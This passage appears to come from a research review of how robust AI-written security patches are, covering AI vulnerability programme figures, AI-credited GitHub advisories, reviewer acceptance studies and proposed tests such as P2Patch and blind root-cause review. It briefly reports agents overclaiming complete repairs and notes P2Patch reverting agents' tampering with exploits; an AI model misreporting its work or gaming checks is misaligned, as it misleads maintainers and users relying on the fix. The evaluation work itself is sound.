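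Anthropic's figures for Project Glasswing and its related scanning cover flaws that AI found, regardless of who fixed them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 (6%), according to a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629 (12%) (Anthropic, 2026).

The low percentage is weak evidence about AI repair. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and warns that they may include false positives, which need no patch. Maintainers had responded to only 3,635 reports, and many had probably had little time to act. On its dashboard, Anthropic says "patched" means that maintainers have created and released a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it. The glossary, *About this dashboard* (2026), however, says only that a patch "has landed", which could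 mean that it was merged but not yet released.

Outsiders have also had trouble matching the totals to individual flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixed entries in Anthropic's public ledger when the company's dashboard showed 421. The ledger had received only two bulk updates by then, so delay may explain some of the gap. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

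### AI-associated fixes in security advisories

Programme totals leave out developers who use an AI tool on their own. Segal, Segal and colleagues looked for some of these developers in *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) by searching for signs of AI in fixes linked from GitHub Security Advisories. These public notices each describe a flaw and the affected versions, and often link to the commit (the recorded code change) that fixed it.

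The researchers collected all 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026 and searched the histories of 7,643 related projects. A commit counted as AI-associated if it met at least one of four rules:

- Its message credits an AI tool, for example by listing Claude as a co-author.
- Its author is a known AI account, such as Copilot's.
- It adds an instruction file for AI agents, such as AGENTS.md.
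- It adds settings for an AI tool, such as a .claude folder.

A match on either of the first two rules is direct evidence that someone credited an AI tool with work on the commit, while a match on the other two shows only that the project was setting one up. An advisory counted only if it linked to the commit itself, so a project's use of AI elsewhere wasn't enough.

This produced 498 advisories, which two of the researchers checked by hand. They removed 29 because the contributor was one of two people named Devin, not the AI agent of that name. Of the remaining 469 advisories, 448 had direct evidence and 21 had only the files or settings.

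Of the 469 advisories, two appeared in 2024, 36 in 2025 and 431 in the first nine months of 2026. They made up 1.0% of reviewed advisories in 2025, and between 6.4% and 9.9% a month from July to September 2026. Flaws of high or critical severity accounted for 53.1% of them, compared with 50.3% of other advisories from the same months, so developers aren't using AI only on trivial flaws.

The mix of flaws was less typical:

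| Type of flaw | AI-associated | Other advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Making a server send requests for the attacker | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Reaching files outside the permitted folder | 10.7% | 7.4% |
| Missing login check on a critical function | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Running the attacker's script in a visitor's browser | 3.8% | 7.6% |

Segal and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect the kinds of projects that adopted AI early. None of these flaws would normally trigger a memory sanitizer, so the false-pass rates from PatchBench and PVBench may be higher or lower than the rates for much of the repair work developers do with AI.

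The true number of AI-assisted fixes is probably well above 469. A developer can paste in code from a chatbot without mentioning it, and some tools add a credit line less consistently than others. Projects often combine several commits into one when they merge a change, which can delete the credit. A fix also isn't counted if the advisory has no link to the commit, or if the project had set up its AI tool earlier and the commit message doesn't mention it.

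Errors also occur in the other direction, since the linked commit may be a test or a release note instead of the fix. A credit line doesn't show whether the AI wrote the whole patch or one comment. Segal and colleagues therefore describe their result as a lower bound on visible attribution and don't claim to have verified who wrote any of the code.

They also measured how long each advisory waited for GitHub's review. GitHub reviews the notice and doesn't test the patch, but the review affects installation because reviewed advisories trigger alerts to developers about vulnerable packages. AI-associated advisories waited an average of 21.95 days, compared with 19.45 days for others from the same months, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

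The AI-associated advisories seem to have been reviewed much faster than those from July 2022 to August 2025, which averaged 35.23 days, but most of the difference comes from the route they took. Some advisories start on GitHub, and others come from the US government's vulnerability database, which used to be the slower route. If the older advisories had used the two routes in the same proportions as the AI-associated ones, they would have averaged 27.39 days. A few extreme delays, including one of more than six years, explain the rest. The typical older advisory was reviewed much sooner.

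The wait has grown for nearly everyone. The median wait for advisories that started on GitHub and had no sign of AI rose from 0.4 days in January 2026 to 41.4 days in September. GitHub attributes the longer waits to a surge in volume. People can't benefit from a correct fix they haven't heard about, so this delay could matter as much as the quality of the patch.

### What a reviewer's approval is worth

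A merge means someone with authority over the code accepted the patch. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, tested how well reviewers make that decision. They showed 72 master's students in computer science correct, partially correct and wrong patches from older repair tools, and asked which they would adopt.

The students recognised wrong patches more easily than correct ones. They didn't mistake partially correct patches for correct ones, though the researchers had expected them to. This is encouraging because it suggests that when reviewers make mistakes, they tend to reject good patches.

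In the second phase, the researchers told the students that some patches came from specialised security tools, which was false for one group. The students then switched to the "security" patches significantly more often, whether or not the patches were correct. A maintainer who receives a patch from a well-known AI security programme may be influenced in the same way, although the experiment didn't test well-known names or experienced maintainers.

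Papotti and colleagues cite an experiment with 150 developers, who were more likely to find a vulnerability when asked to review for security. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement.

The chance that a merged patch is good depends on the share of good patches reviewers receive as well as on their skill. Suppose 60 of every 100 patches are good, which is close to the share of Codex's PoC-blocking patches that passed all of PatchBench's checks. If reviewers accept 80% of the good patches and 20% of the bad ones (both rates are invented), they merge 48 good patches and 8 bad ones, so one merged patch in seven is bad. If they accept 40% of the bad ones instead, one merged patch in four is bad.

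The second case may better fit today's agents, whose mistakes can be harder to spot than those of older tools. For example, ContraFix's patch for GPAC had a mistake even though every changed line was correct.

AI reviewers may not stop insecure code that passes basic checks. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 runs by seven agent systems, some of which assign one agent to review another's work. They confirmed 170 cases in which code passed the basic checks but was insecure, and the AI reviewers hadn't stopped them. But this count includes only the failures that got through, so it doesn't show how many the reviewers caught. The systems also used GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than current models.

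### How often human fixes fail

People write incomplete fixes too. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Li and Paxson examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They found that 7% of the fixes did not fully remove the flaw and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way.

Comparing that 7% with the 42% of passing AI patches that failed the maintainer tests in PVBench would be unfair to AI. The human fixes had already gone through the projects' own review, while the AI patches came straight from the agent. Also, nobody systematically ran new tests on the human fixes, so the 7% leaves out unnoticed failures.

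Attackers notice some incomplete fixes. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies previously unknown flaws, counted 18 zero-days that attackers had used in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. The count leaves out patches that held, so it doesn't show how often human-written fixes fail. It does show that incomplete fixes were a serious problem before AI agents wrote many patches, and that a variant exploit is a realistic test for any patch.

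### Obstacles to a direct comparison

A fair comparison would follow AI-written and human-written fixes over the same period and record how many of each failed. No programme or study described here does this. Segal and colleagues come closest because they compared advisories from the same months, but they measured waiting times and didn't check whether the fixes failed.

Missing labels make it harder to compare the failure rates of AI and human fixes. Suppose 10% of AI fixes and 5% of human fixes eventually fail, but 30% of the fixes counted as human are unlabelled AI work. The "human" group would then have a failure rate of 6.5%, and the measured gap would shrink from 5 percentage points to 3.5. Joint authorship also makes fixes hard to classify, such as when a model drafts a patch, an engineer corrects it and a maintainer rewrites half.

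Most of the 469 AI-associated advisories are also less than a year old, and someone may need much longer than that to find a way around a fix. When that happens, the project often publishes a new advisory, and a researcher has to trace the new attack back to the earlier fix.

AI-written and human-written fixes may also address different kinds of flaws. If developers give AI the easier ones, its fixes will hold more often even if it is no better at repair.

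If security researchers distrust AI-written fixes and so test them more aggressively than human-written ones, they will find more failures in them, and the human-written fixes will look safer than they are.

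## What a convincing test of robustness would require

The most direct test of whether AI-written fixes hold up would be to track them after release, alongside human-written ones. That takes a year or more, but quicker tests can weed out many bad patches first. Each test below catches problems that the ones above it can miss.

| Step | What it catches | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws, with no copy of the fix in reach | Scores that rest on remembered or copied fixes | Wrong patches that pass a weak check |
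| Variant exploits | Guards that fit only the known PoC | Attacks that nobody generated |
| Maintainer tests and output comparison | Broken features and wrong output | Behaviour that the chosen inputs don't reach |
| Blind expert review | Patches that hide a symptom | Mistakes that look like good code |
| A fresh attacker | Ways around this particular patch | Attacks that need more time or skill |
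| Follow-up after release | Faulty releases and failures in real use | Failures that nobody notices |

### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

An agent can't remember or copy a fix that doesn't exist. PatchBench only approximates that condition, by moving old flaws into newer, altered code. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, went further by including flaws that they had reported privately and that were still unpatched. As a result, they can't yet publish the code, exploits or patches, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work.

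An unfixed flaw also has no maintainer test and no trusted repaired version to compare output against. Evaluators could store the agent's patch before the official fix exists, then grade it once the maintainers have published theirs.

The checks need testing too. For one task, Heldt and colleagues ran their checks on a deliberately broken version of the program. Seven checks meant to detect failures passed it, though a separate check caught the problem. An agent's own report can't replace outside checks either. On the nonpublic flaws, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 cases, and in 9 of those the patch got less than full marks.

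### Rating patches for root cause

In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) used expert review only for patches that had passed automatic checks, because expert review is slow. They compared their own agent, Kumushi, with Codex on 178 C and C++ flaws, using GPT-5.2 for both.

The automatic checks required a patch to compile, stop the PoC, pass the project's tests, and stop every crashing variant found in 12 hours of fuzzing that started from the PoC. Kumushi produced 152 patches that passed and Codex produced 153, so the checks couldn't distinguish the two agents.

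Three raters from a pool of eight graduate students with experience in security research then judged each patch. Each rater ran the PoC and worked out the root cause before labelling the patch a root-cause fix or a symptom patch and giving a written reason. Raters worked alone and didn't know which agent had written the patch, and the majority label counted. They could look at the developers' fix but didn't have to treat it as correct.

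They labelled 57 of the 305 patches (19%) as symptom patches, 34 by Codex and 23 by Kumushi. On the 144 flaws where both agents had a surviving patch, the raters preferred Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and called the rest equal. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

One of the flaws was in the audio library libsndfile, where a malformed file could specify a block size that didn't fit its number of channels. Codex worked out the correct rule for block sizes, but its final patch mostly guarded the places where the program later wrote too far. Kumushi's patch applied the rule when the program first read the file and rejected any file that broke it.

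Any two raters agreed on the root-cause label about 81% of the time for Codex's patches and 86% for Kumushi's. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, since most patches got the same label. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.57 for Codex and 0.62 for Kumushi. That is good enough to compare large groups of patches, but not very reliable for judging a single patch.

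The comparison between the agents is less fair than the rating method. Kumushi's instructions included advice on writing good fixes, while Codex's didn't. Kumushi also cost an average of $4.02 per flaw, compared with $0.86 for Codex.

Filtering also saves less time as agents improve. The automatic checks eliminated only 51 of the two agents' 356 attempts, leaving 305 to review. Wang and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that reviewing a patch takes 16 minutes. At that rate, reviewing each of the 305 three times would take about 244 hours.

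Older detection software can't tell whether a patch fully fixes a flaw. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, tested seven vulnerability detectors on flaws that had needed more than one patch, using code from before and after the final patch. Every detector labelled less than half of the code correctly. The study left out large language models, which might have seen the fixes in training.

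### P2Patch: attacking each patch during repair

The repair system P2Patch uses attacks both to test a patch and to improve it. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for this with a human-written fix in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could write files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016, the maintainers added a check that each file's path starts with the folder's path. But if the folder is /tmp/x/target, a file in /tmp/x/target_EVIL also passes, because its path starts with the same characters. More than nine years later, the maintainers changed the check to require a separator after the folder's name.

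P2Patch looks for gaps like this before it accepts a patch:

1. An attacking agent gets a description of the flaw and writes an exploit that works on the vulnerable program.
2. A patching agent edits the program until that exploit fails.
3. The attacking agent studies the patched program and looks for another exploit for the same flaw.
4. If it finds one, the patching agent must block that too. The two agents repeat this for up to four rounds.
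5. The system replays every exploit and runs regression tests. Two people then review the patch without knowing which model or set-up produced it.

Ordinary software, rather than either agent, determines whether an exploit worked, failed or gave no clear result. A timeout or a broken build counts as unclear, so a patch gets no credit for breaking the test. The system also undoes any changes the attacking agent makes to weaken the program, and any changes the patching agent makes to tamper with the exploits.

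Iranmanesh and colleagues ran P2Patch on 101 flaws in Java, C and C++, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both agents. In 41 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the first exploit. The software didn't check how different the new exploits were, so some may be the same attack in a different form.

The researchers graded the final patches with 324 exploits that people had written separately and neither agent had seen. The official fixes block all 324. Another 66 exploits work even against the official fixes.

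| | One repair attempt | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen exploits blocked, average per flaw | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Exploits blocked that the official fix misses, average per flaw | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Average cost per flaw | $0.45 | $2.09 |

The gain on the first measure is modest, and 81 of the 101 flaws got the same score either way. Just giving the patching agent a working exploit had no statistically detectable effect. The repeated attacks produced a clearer gain and didn't lower the score on any flaw. The choice of model mattered about as much. With GLM 5.2, P2Patch blocked 92.1% of the unseen exploits.

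### Whether a check used in repair can also grade the patch

P2Patch accepted patches for 98 flaws, and each patch had blocked every exploit found during its repair. Yet 22 of these patches failed to stop at least one of the unseen exploits. In at least 18 of the 22 cases, the attacking agent had stopped finding new exploits before it reached the four-round limit.

A check used during repair can still reject a patch, but passing it is weak evidence that the patch is correct, because the agent kept editing until the patch passed.

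A grader can repeat the same kind of check with new inputs, such as exploits from a different attacker. New exploits from the same attacker are less useful because they may miss the same things as the earlier ones. In P2Patch, one model produced both the attack and the patch, so a misunderstanding of the flaw could affect both.

Unseen exploits also lose their value once they are public. Iranmanesh and colleagues have released most of theirs, which lets others check the results but also lets developers tune their systems to these exploits. Future models may also train on them. Later graders will need new exploits or ones that have been kept private.

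### A fresh attacker with a fixed budget

A stronger test would use an attacker, human or AI, who had no part in the repair. The attacker should get the patched program, the code change and the original exploit, since a real attacker could have all three after release. The attacker should also have the same budget for every patch, such as eight hours of an expert's time or $200 of model use. Someone must confirm that each successful attack uses the original flaw, because an unrelated bug doesn't mean the patch failed.

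A failed attack means little if the attacker isn't very good. The organisers can measure the attacker's skill by mixing in fixes they know are incomplete. Suppose it breaks 30 of 50 such fixes, or 60%. If it then breaks 6% of the new patches, the true share that can be broken is probably closer to 10%.

Heldt and colleagues ran the closest thing to this test. After a defending agent had stopped the first exploit, they tried other exploits on the same version of the software. At least one worked in 92 of 524 cases (18%). Some of these versions were unfinished, so 18% isn't the failure rate of completed patches.

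In a related experiment, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This result is less bad for defenders than it sounds, because the attacker also won if the repair didn't build or broke a feature. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. The agents' sessions also continued from round to round, so the attacker didn't start each round fresh.

### Formal proof

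Unlike testing, a mathematical proof covers every input. It works best when the safety rule is short, such as "the program never frees the same memory twice".

The main risk is choosing the wrong rule to prove. Someone could prove that the 2016 version of plexus-utils accepts only paths that start with the folder's path. The proof would be valid, but the flaw would remain. Someone could also prove that the PHP patch is memory-safe even though range(9.9, '0') returns an error instead of a list.

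A proof also depends on assumptions about the compiler, the libraries and the hardware, and someone has to recheck it when the code changes. Reviewers should examine the rule as carefully as the patch, and still run ordinary tests for behaviour that the rule doesn't cover.

### A field study of AI and human fixes

A field study should start tracking each fix when someone proposes it, and record at that point whether an AI, a person or both wrote it. If it tracked only merged fixes, it would miss the ones that projects rejected.

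The researchers should match AI and human fixes by type of flaw and severity, and preferably by project and release date. They should also match by how much code each fix has to change, because developers may give AI the small, local fixes that Wheeler thinks suit it best. If a project agrees, randomly choosing whether AI or a human drafts each fix would be better still, because matching can't account for everything that makes a flaw hard to fix.

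The same reviewers should assess both groups without knowing who wrote each fix, and the same fresh attacker should test both. Over the next year, the researchers would count three kinds of failure:

- **Bypasses:** someone exploits the original flaw in the fixed version.
- **Reversions:** the project removes the fix.
- **Follow-up advisories:** the project or a vulnerability database announces that the fix was incomplete or caused a new flaw.

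A fix that fails in two ways should count once in the total, but the study should also report each kind of failure separately. A bypass means the flaw is still open, while a project may remove a secure fix because it broke a feature.

The field study would miss many failures if it relied on advisories alone. *X.js* (2026) tested known exploits on packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, and found 94 advisories whose exploit still worked on the version listed as patched. Some of these advisories may name the wrong version, but two packages, downloaded more than 980,000 and 500,000 times a week, were still vulnerable in their latest release. The field study should therefore rerun the original exploit on the released version.

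Researchers also need to search each project's history, because a study that relied only on public vulnerability records would miss later corrections that nobody had added to them. Some records do link to later corrections. Qi and colleagues found examples for the Linux kernel, so *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), a study of the kernel, goes too far in stating that public records never do.

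The evidence is mixed on whether a year is long enough. Qi and colleagues give the time from first to last patch for 518 incomplete fixes, and it was less than a year for 514 of them. However, they counted only later patches listed under the same vulnerability number, and a late discovery may get a new number. For example, *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a flaw in the Python library PyYAML that got its own number because the fix for an earlier flaw was incomplete. Iranmanesh and colleagues identified 14 gaps in official fixes that the projects later closed, after a median of just over two years. A one-year study would have missed more than half of these, so researchers should publish after a year and keep watching.

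### How many fixes the study needs

Suppose the researchers follow *n* fixes and none of them fails. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 fixes and no failures, the researchers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%, and they would need roughly 475 fixes in total to get it back to 1%.

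Comparing two groups takes more. Suppose 5% of human fixes and 10% of AI fixes fail. A study with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the usual standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of fixes needed in each group is:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

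Both calculations assume that the fixes are independent. Fixes in one project share code, maintainers and tests, so they may fail for the same reason. If each project contributes *m* fixes and the correlation between their outcomes is *r*, the study needs about 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r* times as many fixes as calculated. With five fixes per project and a correlation of 0.2, that is 1.8 times as many.

Grouping flaws by repository can make a result much less precise. Heldt and colleagues compared attack and repair on 209 known flaws from 46 code repositories. For Claude Opus 4.7, the margin of error on the difference between attack and repair spanned 17 percentage points when they treated the flaws as separate and 31 points when they grouped them by repository. The two calculations used different methods, but widening the margin that much is like losing more than two thirds of the sample. Comparing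 AI and human fixes within the same project would recover some of the lost precision.

The calculations also assume that researchers find every failure. If they find only half, a 1% limit on the failures they find means a 2% limit on all failures. Rates of 5% and 10% would look like 2.5% and 5%, which are harder to tell apart.

| Assumptions | Upper limit after no failures in 300 fixes | Fixes per group to tell 5% from 10% |
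|---|---|---|
| Independent fixes, all failures found | 1.0% | 430 |
| Five fixes per project, correlation 0.2 | 1.8% | 780 |
| Independent fixes, half of failures found | 2.0% | 900 |
| Both problems | 3.6% | 1,620 |

Observed rates may well be this low. Qi and colleagues found recorded evidence of an incomplete fix for 641 of 25,113 vulnerabilities, or 2.6%. Finding enough AI-written fixes could also be hard. Segal and colleagues found 431 AI-associated advisories from the first nine months of 2026, barely enough for the smallest version of this study.

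### What a repair score should disclose

Le and colleagues propose that anyone who reports a repair score should publish five things:

- the exact instructions given to the agent, including any for particular flaws
- the agent's tools and network access
- where the source code came from, and what the researchers removed from it, such as later project history
- the checks that a patch had to pass
- an analysis of the failures that separates bad patches from timeouts and faults in the grading software

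They also recommend reporting exploit-test and maintainer-test results side by side, and showing how the score changes when the agent doesn't get the PoC or build instructions. None of the five agent benchmarks they surveyed dealt with all nine problems they looked for.

A report that makes a claim about defence should include the number of flaws and projects tested, the number of attempts and amount of money used on each flaw, and the checks the agent could run for itself. It should give separate figures for exploits that still worked after the patch and for broken behaviour. If experts reviewed the patches, the report should include how often they agreed. If an attacker tested them, it should include the attacker's budget and success rate on fixes known to be bad.

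### The cost of checking and the cost of waiting

Most of these checks are practical for a single patch. P2Patch took a median of 26 minutes per flaw, Wang and colleagues' fuzzing took 12 hours, and three expert reviews at 16 minutes each would take 48 minutes. Expert time becomes a problem at scale, since three reviews of all 860 fixes in the smallest two-group study would take about 690 hours. A project with many patches could run the automatic checks on all of them and reserve expert review and fresh attackers for severe flaws and a random sample of the rest.

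Checking also delays the fix, but a false fix can leave users exposed for much longer. Suppose one patch in five leaves the flaw open, and the team would take 100 days to notice. Releasing every patch immediately leaves users exposed for an average of 20 days per patch. If a one-day check catches half of the bad patches, the average falls to about 11 days, counting the day spent checking but not the time to redo rejected patches.

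These numbers are invented. A day's delay does more harm if attackers are already using the flaw, in which case the team can release a stopgap first. Chamilo, an online learning platform, had a flaw that let attackers upload dangerous files. Qi and colleagues describe how its developers first blocked direct access to the upload folders, then added a file filter 16 days later. A quick AI-written patch could be a similar stopgap while the slower checks run.
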